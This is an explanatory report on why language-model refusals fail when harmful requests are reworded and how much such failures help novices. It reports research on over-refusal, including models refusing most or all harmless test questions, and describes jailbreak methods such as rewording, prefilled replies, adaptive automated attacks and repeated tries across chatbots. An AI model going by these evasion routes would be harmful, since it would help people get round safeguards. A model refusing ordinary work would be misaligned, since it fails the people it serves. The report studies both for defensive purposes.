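# Why chatbot refusals fail when requests are reworded, and how much that helps novices seeking violent or criminal help

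## How chatbots refuse, and what counts as help to a novice

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn how to continue a conversation by training on enormous amounts of text. That text covers explosives, fraud and burglary, so a model that answered every question would also answer people who want to hurt or rob someone. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests. A reply that does so is called a refusal.

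When a model refuses a request, a user can sometimes get the same help by changing the request's phrasing or framing while keeping its aim. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

A failed refusal helps a criminal only if the chatbot's answer is correct and more useful than what they could have found with a search engine. Experts can often manage without a chatbot, so concern about violence and crime centres on novices, people without training or experience in the task they attempt.

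### From the text box to the account review

A request for help with an attack may go through an input filter before the model responds. The filter is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text as allowed or not. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to the company's Fable models and check everything the model takes in, including files and web search results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, built new training data from them and retrained it. When the classifier flags a biology question, a less capable model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

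If the request gets through, the model writes a reply, which may be a refusal. It generates "I can't help with that" by the same process it uses to generate a recipe, and whether it refuses depends on how it has learned to respond to similar text.

A chatbot system can block an answer after the model has started writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes two mechanisms. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. The second mechanism is a fast classifier that scans every conversation for sensitive topics and passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer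 with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

The last layer acts on the user's account. OpenAI may suspend or ban an account or, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, switch a higher-risk user to a setting in which the model refuses a broader range of requests. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection followed by trained reviewers, who read the flagged exchange in context. The reviewers can revoke access, users can appeal, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Such review cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but it can limit how many more they get.

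These layers do not cover all subjects equally. The fast classifier in OpenAI's system checks for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biology and AI development as the subjects of requests that trigger a switch to another model. Neither list includes shootings, assaults or robbery. Judging by the companies' descriptions, preventing help with those crimes probably depends more on the model's refusal and on later account review.

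Refusal is a model-level safeguard, a learned behavior that comes with every copy of the model. Filters, bans and human review are system-level safeguards, which exist only where the developer runs them. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, is not subject to the developer's filters or human review, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

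The distinction matters for reading test results because a user who gets no answer often cannot tell which layer stopped it. Testers can find out only if the developer lets them switch layers off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had that access for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested the same underlying model with all safeguards running, with the system-level biology classifiers off, and without either level of biology safeguard. A failure rate measured on the bare model measures how good the refusals are, but it overstates how often a member of the public would get the answer.

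### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one through further training, most simply on example conversations that pair a request with the reply they want. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. After training on enough harmful requests paired with refusals, the model tends to refuse similar requests.

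Developers also train chatbots on preferences. The model writes several replies to a request, people or another model mark the better ones, and a separate model learns from those marks how to score replies. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, lists this kind of human feedback among the known ways to reinforce safeguards.

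Both the examples and the scores are based on written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses such rules in training. Developers attach the relevant policy to a request and give both to a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. A judging model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy and train on the request, the working and the answer, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without being shown it.

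After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and receives a reward for each. In older refusal training the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced this with a product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here *s* is how closely the reply follows the safety policy and *h* is how helpful it is, either directly or by offering safe alternatives. To use invented numbers, a detailed answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1 gets 0.2, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something harmless might get 0.6. The policy changed along with the reward. It used to depend on whether the user seemed to be seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would materially lower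 the barrier to harm. The model may therefore give a broad overview where it once had to decline, unless the user states an intent to do harm.

As a result, some replies are neither refusals nor full answers. A tester who counts everything except a flat refusal as a safety failure will count harmless overviews too. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) instead propose a graded measure, in which 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the same model would give without safeguards.

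Whichever mix of these the developer uses, the model learns its tendency to refuse from particular texts, and that tendency may not extend to a request in unfamiliar words. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's earlier o3 model refusing one version of a request and fully answering another that asked for the same information. Training a model harder to refuse can also make it decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safe replies to the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 0.978 for not over-refusing harmless requests, down from Sol's 0.989.

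### Uplift and the control group

The help that matters is usually called uplift, but organisations use the word in conflicting senses, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, which involves no people. For judging refusals, the useful definition of uplift is how much better people do with a chatbot than with the next best source, usually the internet alone.

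Researchers therefore need a control group of participants who attempt the same task without the chatbot. If 30 out of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot's help, the chatbot may have taught them something, or 30 in 100 might have managed with a search engine. Researchers should also assign people to the groups at random. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in its glossary that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to differences between the people. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated ones might all choose the chatbot.

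*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned novices, in equal proportions, to a group with language models or a group with only the internet, and gave both groups the same five laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

Keeping the control group away from AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, notes that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot at home in the evening. If the chatbot being tested does help, this outside AI use improves the control group's results and shrinks the measured uplift. A study that finds no difference therefore needs to check what the control group actually used.

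Studies also have to settle who counts as a novice and which chatbot the novices get. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. A trial with safeguards switched off measures how much help the chatbot can give without refusals, while a trial of the public product measures how much help novices get despite them. Clymer and colleagues want the second measurement for a release decision. They estimate the risk with the safeguarded assistant available, subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant, and call the difference uplift.

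Researchers report the size of an uplift in several ways. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of the control group succeed, compared with 30% of the chatbot group.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30% − 10% | 20 percentage points |
| Ratio | 30% ÷ 10% | 3 |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | about 3.9 |

The odds are the number of successes for each failure, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The chatbot users were three times as likely to succeed, but the odds ratio was 3.9, which is easy to misread as "almost four times as likely".

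The ratio can also be misleading. If success rises from 1% to 3%, the ratio is again 3, but only two more people in a hundred succeed. If it rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio is only 1.6, but thirty more people in a hundred succeed. The difference is a better guide to how many additional people could do harm, and a ratio means little unless the control group's success rate is reported with it.

Sample size matters as much as the choice of measure. With ten people in each group, the invented trial would have three successes in the chatbot group and one in the other. If four of the twenty people were going to succeed whatever they used, random assignment alone would put at least three of them in the chatbot group about 29% of the time. With two hundred people in each group, chance would almost never produce the same percentages.

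Published trials measure help in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. One reports ratios (2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.70 for Sonnet 4), another tests a difference in average scores, and a laboratory pilot with ten participants reports only passes and fails. Readers need the underlying numbers to rank these results by size.

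### From a request to a crime

The claim that failed refusals give novices help with violence or crime depends on several smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **A person with harmful intent asks a chatbot.** Police files, court records and company reports bear on this. Laboratory tests cannot, because the people in them are volunteers.
2. **The chatbot refuses.** Testers can check by posing as ordinary users. If it answers straight away, things are worse, but rewording has nothing to do with it.
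3. **The person rewords the request.** Red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make safeguards fail, shows what skilled and motivated people can do. Whether an angry amateur keeps trying is a different matter.
4. **The new wording gets an answer.** It has to get past the filters as well as the model, so a test of the model alone is not enough.
5. **The answer is correct.** A fluent reply can be wrong, and it takes someone who knows the subject to say so.
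6. **The answer adds something.** Only a comparison with a control group can show this.
7. **The person can act on it.** Money, materials, manual skill and nerve all come in here, and written tests capture little of them.

The conclusion is weaker if any step fails, and doubts add up quickly. Suppose, generously, that each of the five steps after a refusal goes the would-be attacker's way four times in five. All five would then do so about a third of the time. Real cases are more complicated because a refused user can easily try again, which makes an eventual answer more likely than any single attempt would suggest, and because someone determined enough to keep rewording may also be more determined to act.

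The weak link also differs from crime to crime. OpenAI's safeguards for biology rest on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a single answer that the safeguards miss would do limited damage. An attack with a knife or a car needs no troubleshooting, and the sixth link is the doubtful one because the attacker may have had little to learn from a chatbot.

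## Experiments on why refusals do not carry over to new wording

Models that refused harmful requests in plain wording have answered most of them once someone reworded them. Addepalli reported in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered none of the plainly worded requests but more than 90% of them after rewording. A model that answers a reworded request has evidently understood it, so the failure must come from how it learned to refuse.

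Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that refusal training covers too few phrasings, which Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization". Another is that it conflicts with the training that makes a model helpful, which they called "competing objectives". *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cites both terms and adds that refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply. Other researchers studied models' internal activity and found that the signal for refusing is partly separate from the signal for harm. These explanations overlap, and few of the experiments isolate one of them.

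### A few thousand blunt requests

Language models are trained on enough text to understand the same request in many different wordings. Refusal training uses far less data, often a few thousand harmful requests in published experiments, and most of those requests are stated directly.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, reproduced the resulting gap in two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, starting from versions that had no chat or safety training. They trained each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 30,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 200 plain harmful requests and on four sets of reworded ones, each with 50 to 200 requests. The training had not covered any of the four kinds of rewording. A separate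 classifier marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

On the plain requests, 3.5% of the smaller model's replies and 1.5% of the larger model's were unsafe. On the reworded sets, the unsafe share ranged from 45.5% to 92% for the smaller model and from 40% to 94.5% for the larger one. The gap between plain and reworded requests therefore remained in the larger model, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

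Adding more examples of the same sort did not reliably close the gap either. The researchers also trained both models on a smaller set of 800 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones. Moving from the small set to the large one cut the 8-billion-parameter model's failures on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but its failures rose on three of the four sets of reworded requests, in one case from 31.5% to 45.5%. The extra training in being helpful may have caused these increases, rather than the added refusal examples, because the number of harmless examples grew twelvefold and the number of harmful ones only about sixfold.

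Wang and colleagues explain the gap with an inequality from research on how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d + \lambda$$

In this inequality, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the failure rate on requests like those in training, and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the rate on reworded ones. The term *d* measures how far apart the two kinds of request are in the model's internal representation, and $\lambda$ is an error that no amount of training could remove. If a model fails on 3.5% of plain requests and 92% of reworded ones, *d* and $\lambda$ together must be large. The inequality doesn't show which of the two is responsible, so the researchers plotted the model's internal activity to examine *d*. Plain harmful requests formed a separate group, while reworded harmful requests appeared among the harmless ones. This fits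 their account, but the activity has thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be separate in a dimension the plot leaves out.

The researchers also tested whether the model was unable to refuse the reworded requests or could refuse them but usually didn't. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the tests above, the researchers always took the most likely word, which gives one fixed reply to each request. In the next test, they picked words at random according to these probabilities, generated many replies to each request, and counted a failure only if every reply was unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the 70-billion-parameter model failed, with a letter for each of the four kinds of rewording.

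| Requests | One fixed reply | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording A | 70 | 37 | 13 |
| Rewording B | 94.5 | 71 | 35 |
| Rewording C | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Rewording D | 72 | 48 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety and that refusal training fails to draw it out consistently. The result is easy to overread. Sampling more replies does not make any single reply safer; it only gives a safe one more chances to turn up. If each reply to a request has the same probability *p* of being safe, the probability that all *N* replies are unsafe is

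$$(1-p)^N$$

If *p* were the same for every request, the 71% failure rate with eight replies for rewording B would mean that *p* is about 4%, and the failure rate with 128 replies would be below 1%. It was 35%, so *p* must vary a great deal between requests. The model gave safe replies to some requests fairly often, but gave none in 128 tries to about a third of them. For that third, the experiment provides no evidence that the model could refuse at all. The classifier would presumably also have counted muddled or irrelevant replies as safe, and random sampling produces some of those.

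The conclusion therefore looks right for most of the reworded requests: the model could have refused, but its most likely reply was something else. This should not reassure anyone relying on the safeguard, because a user sees one reply at a time.

### Refusal against helpfulness

Developers reward a model for doing what users ask and also for refusing some requests. Both kinds of training affect how the model responds to a harmful request, and new wording can change which one prevails. If the two goals really compete, strengthening refusal should make the model less helpful, which researchers can measure.

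*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on two models: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 7 billion. The researchers measured how often each version complied with harmful requests, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, and how often it refused harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Training | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused |
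|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| More refusal examples | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Altering internal activity (RepBend) | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Linking harm and refusal (HARC) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

In both models, more refusal examples cut harmful answers by more than half but at least doubled refusals of harmless questions. Qwen with RepBend has the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, but it also refused every harmless question in the test. OpenAI's biology scores for GPT-6 Astra show a much milder form of this trade-off.

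The bottom row shows that HARC, the method Chua and colleagues propose, reduced both kinds of error on these tests, so the conflict is not inevitable. HARC works on signals inside the model, which the experiments described below help to explain.

### The first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on those before it. A reply that opens with an apology therefore tends to continue as a refusal, even if the model has had no safety training.

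Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, demonstrated this with 330 harmful instructions. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each reply with a few words of apology and refusal and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The figures for the safety-trained versions were 0% for Llama 2 and 2.1% for Gemma, so the added words made the models without safety training look about as safe as those with it.

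If so little is enough, training may change little else. To check, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and walked the trained and untrained versions of each model through them one token at a time. At each position *k* they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models rate the possible next tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

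Here *x* is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer already in place. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model behaved much like the one without that training. The probability that it would complete the harmful answer rose from near zero to more than 50% as more of that answer was already in place. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

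Researchers trace the model's habit of refusing only at the start of a reply to how developers train it. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because they wouldn't naturally write half a burglary plan and then decline to finish it. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct the habit because it scores the replies the model writes, and a model that nearly always opens with an apology rarely writes the half-finished harmful answers that would be penalized.

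Yuan, Jiao and colleagues gave 800 jailbreak prompts to Meta's chat version of Llama 3 and counted where in the responses refusals occurred. The 8-billion-parameter model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later than that twice. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2. A model that decides this early must rely on the request alone, which is what rewording changes, because it has not yet written any harmful content that might reveal the aim.

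Their remedy was to train on replies that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal, with the break at every possible position. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with ordinary safety training failed on 70.6% of attempts, averaged over six kinds of attack. With the new training it failed on 8.8%, and its average score on tests of maths, general knowledge and instruction-following fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. Two of the six kinds of attack still succeeded more than a fifth of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later used a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

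Shallow alignment explains why a model that starts to comply rarely stops, but not why rewording a request gets it to start. The narrow range of training examples is still the better explanation for that. The evidence for shallow alignment also comes from models that answer immediately. Many current models write pages of reasoning first, so their first chance to refuse comes before the visible reply.

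### Recognising harm without refusing

While a language model reads a prompt, its internal activity at each token amounts to a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful prompts, average them again over harmless ones, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

The result *v* is a direction, a pattern that is stronger in one group of prompts than in the other. In 2024 researchers reported that refusal in many open models depended on a single such direction. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too.

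More recent work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, requests too vague to answer and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Many of the directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts they had to decline for other reasons, such as missing information.

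Strengthening any of the 11 directions, though, had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and which direction was strengthened mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues describe this as one control knob. They attribute it to a core of internal features that the categories share, with more specialised features around it.

A model can show a strong refusal signal without having classed the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Llama and Qwen at two points in the prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's request, internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to answer the harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, it grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

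The researchers then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They took harmless requests, added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and strengthened one signal at a time. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from no to yes. The model generally still answered no when they strengthened the refusal signal, even though the same change makes it refuse harmless requests when it replies to them directly.

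An invented example shows how this can let a reworded request through. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 0.50. A burglar asks it for help twice, in different words, and a tenant who has lost a key asks it a harmless question.

| Request | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Refuses above 0.50 | Refuses above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, first wording | 0.81 | 0.63 | Refusal | Refusal |
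| Burglar, second wording | 0.78 | 0.44 | Answer | Refusal |
| Tenant | 0.20 | 0.42 | Answer | Refusal |

The model's harm signal is nearly the same for the burglar's two wordings, but its refusal signal is above the threshold for the first and below it for the second. If the threshold is lowered to 0.40, the model refuses the second wording but also refuses the tenant. A model that used the harm signal to decide, with any threshold between 0.20 and 0.78, would handle all three requests correctly.

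HARC tries to bring a model closer to that. For each harmful prompt in training, Chua and colleagues add a penalty:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The two *p* terms are the strengths of the harm and refusal signals, and *m* is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. For harmless prompts, a corresponding penalty pushes both signals down. Both penalties also apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Training therefore makes the two signals rise and fall together, which would explain why the method could reduce harmful answers without refusing more harmless prompts.

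Before designing HARC, Chua and colleagues examined how successful jailbreaks affect a model's harm and refusal signals. One kind suppressed only the refusal signal, a second suppressed only the harm signal, and a third suppressed both. With the first two kinds, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but by then it was too late to change course. With the third kind, the signal was only moderate even at that stage, and HARC reduced the success rate least, from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34% on Qwen. HARC trains the model to connect the harm signal to refusal, so it helps less when that signal is weak.

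A failed refusal can mean that the model did not detect the harm in the reworded request, or that it detected the harm and complied anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. If the model has lost the harm signal, it needs more or better safety data, but if it has the signal and doesn't use it, the way it acts on the signal needs repair. Zhao and colleagues found plenty of unused signal. On one class of reworded requests, a detector that read Qwen 2's own harm signal caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

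*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) suggests why a model's refusal signal can differ from its representation of moral content. It examines OLMo 3, an open-weight model with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during its initial training and survived chat training fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the versions before and after. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest earlier counterpart, so it formed largely after the initial training. Removing it cut the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's score on moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75).

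In OLMo 3, refusals depended on a narrow signal for harm and drew little on the rest of that moral content. Llama 3.1 drew on moral content more broadly, while the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could lead it either to refuse or to comply. The main causal test used only 42 pairs of requests and one model with 7 billion parameters, so it provides limited evidence for a general theory.

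### Training models to reason about the rules

If a model can detect that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse, making it reason before answering might help. Wang and colleagues tested this in the second half of their study. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o, reason about each harmful request under written guidelines, then trained new copies of the Llama models on the reasoning and refusals with the guidelines removed. OpenAI does something similar with its safety policies.

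The average failure rate across the four kinds of rewording fell from 61% to 16% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. Rewording B had caused the larger refusal-trained model to fail 94.5% of the time, but neither new model failed against it. The new models still failed on 44% and 38% of requests with rewording D.

A harder test used another language model to keep revising each request, with at least 60 attempts per request. The refusal-trained models failed on 96% and 94% of requests, and the reasoning models on 68% and 58%. The researchers then wrote one sentence of guidance based on the successful attempts and put it before each request. The reasoning models' failure rates dropped to 14% and 4%, while the smaller refusal-trained model's rate stayed at 96%. This is a good argument for reasoning, since developers can steer such a model without retraining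 it, but the test measured the guidance against an attack the researchers had already studied.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Against rewording A, a small model trained only to reason failed 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the same model trained to refuse. Adding a step in which the model rated the safety of its own reasoning reduced failures to 11%. Even then, the model sometimes gave its reasoning the worst possible rating and still produced the harmful answer, which is another example of the separation of harm and refusal, this time in the model's own text. Failures fell to 4.5% only when the final reply had to take account of the rating.

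Other researchers have found similar mismatches between a model's reasoning and its reply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identified harmful prompts and kept a strong tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning, but lost it just before the answer began. *RAPO* (2026) reports that a one-sentence safety judgement within the reasoning does not reliably protect against jailbreaks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that ordinary reasoning training with no harmful content made some models more compliant, and their reasoning began to lead them away from refusing even undisguised requests. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training largely corrected this.

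The remaining gap seems widest when the harmful aim is not stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two small reasoning models with extra safety training. Both responded safely to every explicit harmful request, but when they had to infer the aim from what they had read, 18% of one model's replies and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

Reasoning may not be the best available fix. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, failures against rewording D fell from 32% to 26%. Two methods that directly train the model's internal activity reduced them to 4% and 2%. The study tested helpfulness only on coding, maths and the use of software tools, so it would not have caught a model that had begun refusing harmless questions.

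### Judging the answer instead of the request

People can phrase a request in many ways, but the dangerous part of the answer stays much the same. OpenAI's safe-completions method uses this by judging the model's reply and rewarding it for being both safe and helpful. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method by giving one copy of a model similar to the company's o4-mini refusal training and another copy safe-completion training, keeping everything else the same.

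The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, collected four replies to each, and had another model grade them. The safe-completion copy did better on dual-use requests, whose purpose might be innocent or harmful. Refusal depends more on wording for these requests than for any others. On openly malicious requests, the two copies did about the same overall, though the safe-completion copy did slightly worse on those about illegal activity.

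Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion copy's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained copy's. They found the safe-completion copy more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The differences between released products were larger. GPT-5's reasoning version was 9 percentage points safer than the older o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these improvements cannot all be attributed to safe-completion training.

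The results are good evidence that judging the output makes a model less sensitive to incidental differences in wording. They are weak evidence about determined users, because none of the prompts came from someone who kept rewording a refused request until it worked. The model also still has to work out what its answer could be used for, which again means inferring an aim the user hasn't stated.

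Tests on more recent models fit the idea that refusals now depend more on what the answer would contain. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a persuasion tactic on models including GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Opus 5. On refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which sought usable instructions, the tactic did not significantly increase compliance for any model. The largest increase was 4 percentage points, and Opus 5 complied less often than before. When the requests were rewritten to change what the answer would provide, the models complied every time with 263 of 265, compared with about 29 expected if the change had made no difference. The rewritten requests asked for something different, so complying with them was not a failure of refusal. The experiments are also a narrow test of persuasion because they used only one tactic.

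### From small open models to large deployed ones

Most evidence about what happens inside models comes from open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Researchers need a model's parameters to read and alter its internal signals, and companies do not publish the parameters of their leading chatbots.

The general mechanisms probably carry over to larger models. Chua and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal in five model families, and their method still worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of that size, where richer internal circuitry might behave differently. Researchers also saw refusals change with the wording in GPT-4o and o3, both leading products at the time, so the basic failure is not confined to small models.

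One model's failure rate is a poor guide to another's. The 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained to refuse failed on between 45.5% and 92% of reworded requests. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which is the same size, failed on between 0% and 32% of requests reworded in the same four ways because Meta had trained it more fully. Increasing size alone can raise the failure rate. The jailbreak that HARC handled worst succeeded 35% of the time against the released 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 68.8% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's better understanding of the disguised request.

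Current chatbots have far more parameters and much more safety training than most of these models. They also usually reason before answering, and often have filters. Experiments on the small models can show how refusals fail, but measuring how often a deployed chatbot's refusals fail requires testing that chatbot.

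## Tests of how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Testers usually give a chatbot's failure rate as the share of harmful requests it answers when they make one attempt at each. Someone who gets a refusal can try again, though, and small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

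$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a safeguard fails 2% of the time, it will almost certainly block a single attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would get past Sol more than 99% of the time and past Astra 59% of the time. These rates are not typical of ordinary use, because OpenAI designs its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models and runs them without the released product's filters. In a harder test, OpenAI gives an automated attacker up to *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

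### Attempts that depend on one another

The formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a chatbot always answers 2 of every 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 98. Its average failure rate is 2%, but someone who repeats a refused request 50 times gains nothing. Real models fall between this case and full independence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the chance of a safe reply varied widely from one request to the next. Such variation makes the formula overstate what plain repetition can achieve.

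A user who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's earlier answers. An average over all the attacks therefore understates what a persistent and adaptable attacker can do.

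Account suspension lowers an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failed one carries a 5% chance of suspension, the probability of success within 50 attempts drops from 64% to about 28%. With suspensions, that probability never exceeds 29% no matter how many attempts the user makes, whereas without them it would reach 98% by 200 attempts. Switching a flagged user to stricter refusals has a similar effect, because it lowers the chance of success on every later attempt.

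But a ban from one company does not apply at another. If the suspended user moves on to a second, third and fourth chatbot with the same odds, the overall chance of success rises back to about 73%.

### Hours of expert work

Some testers measure the effort needed to defeat safeguards instead of the failure rate, which depends heavily on how often and how cleverly someone tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. These experts usually work with the developer's cooperation, unlike the US government's covert testers.

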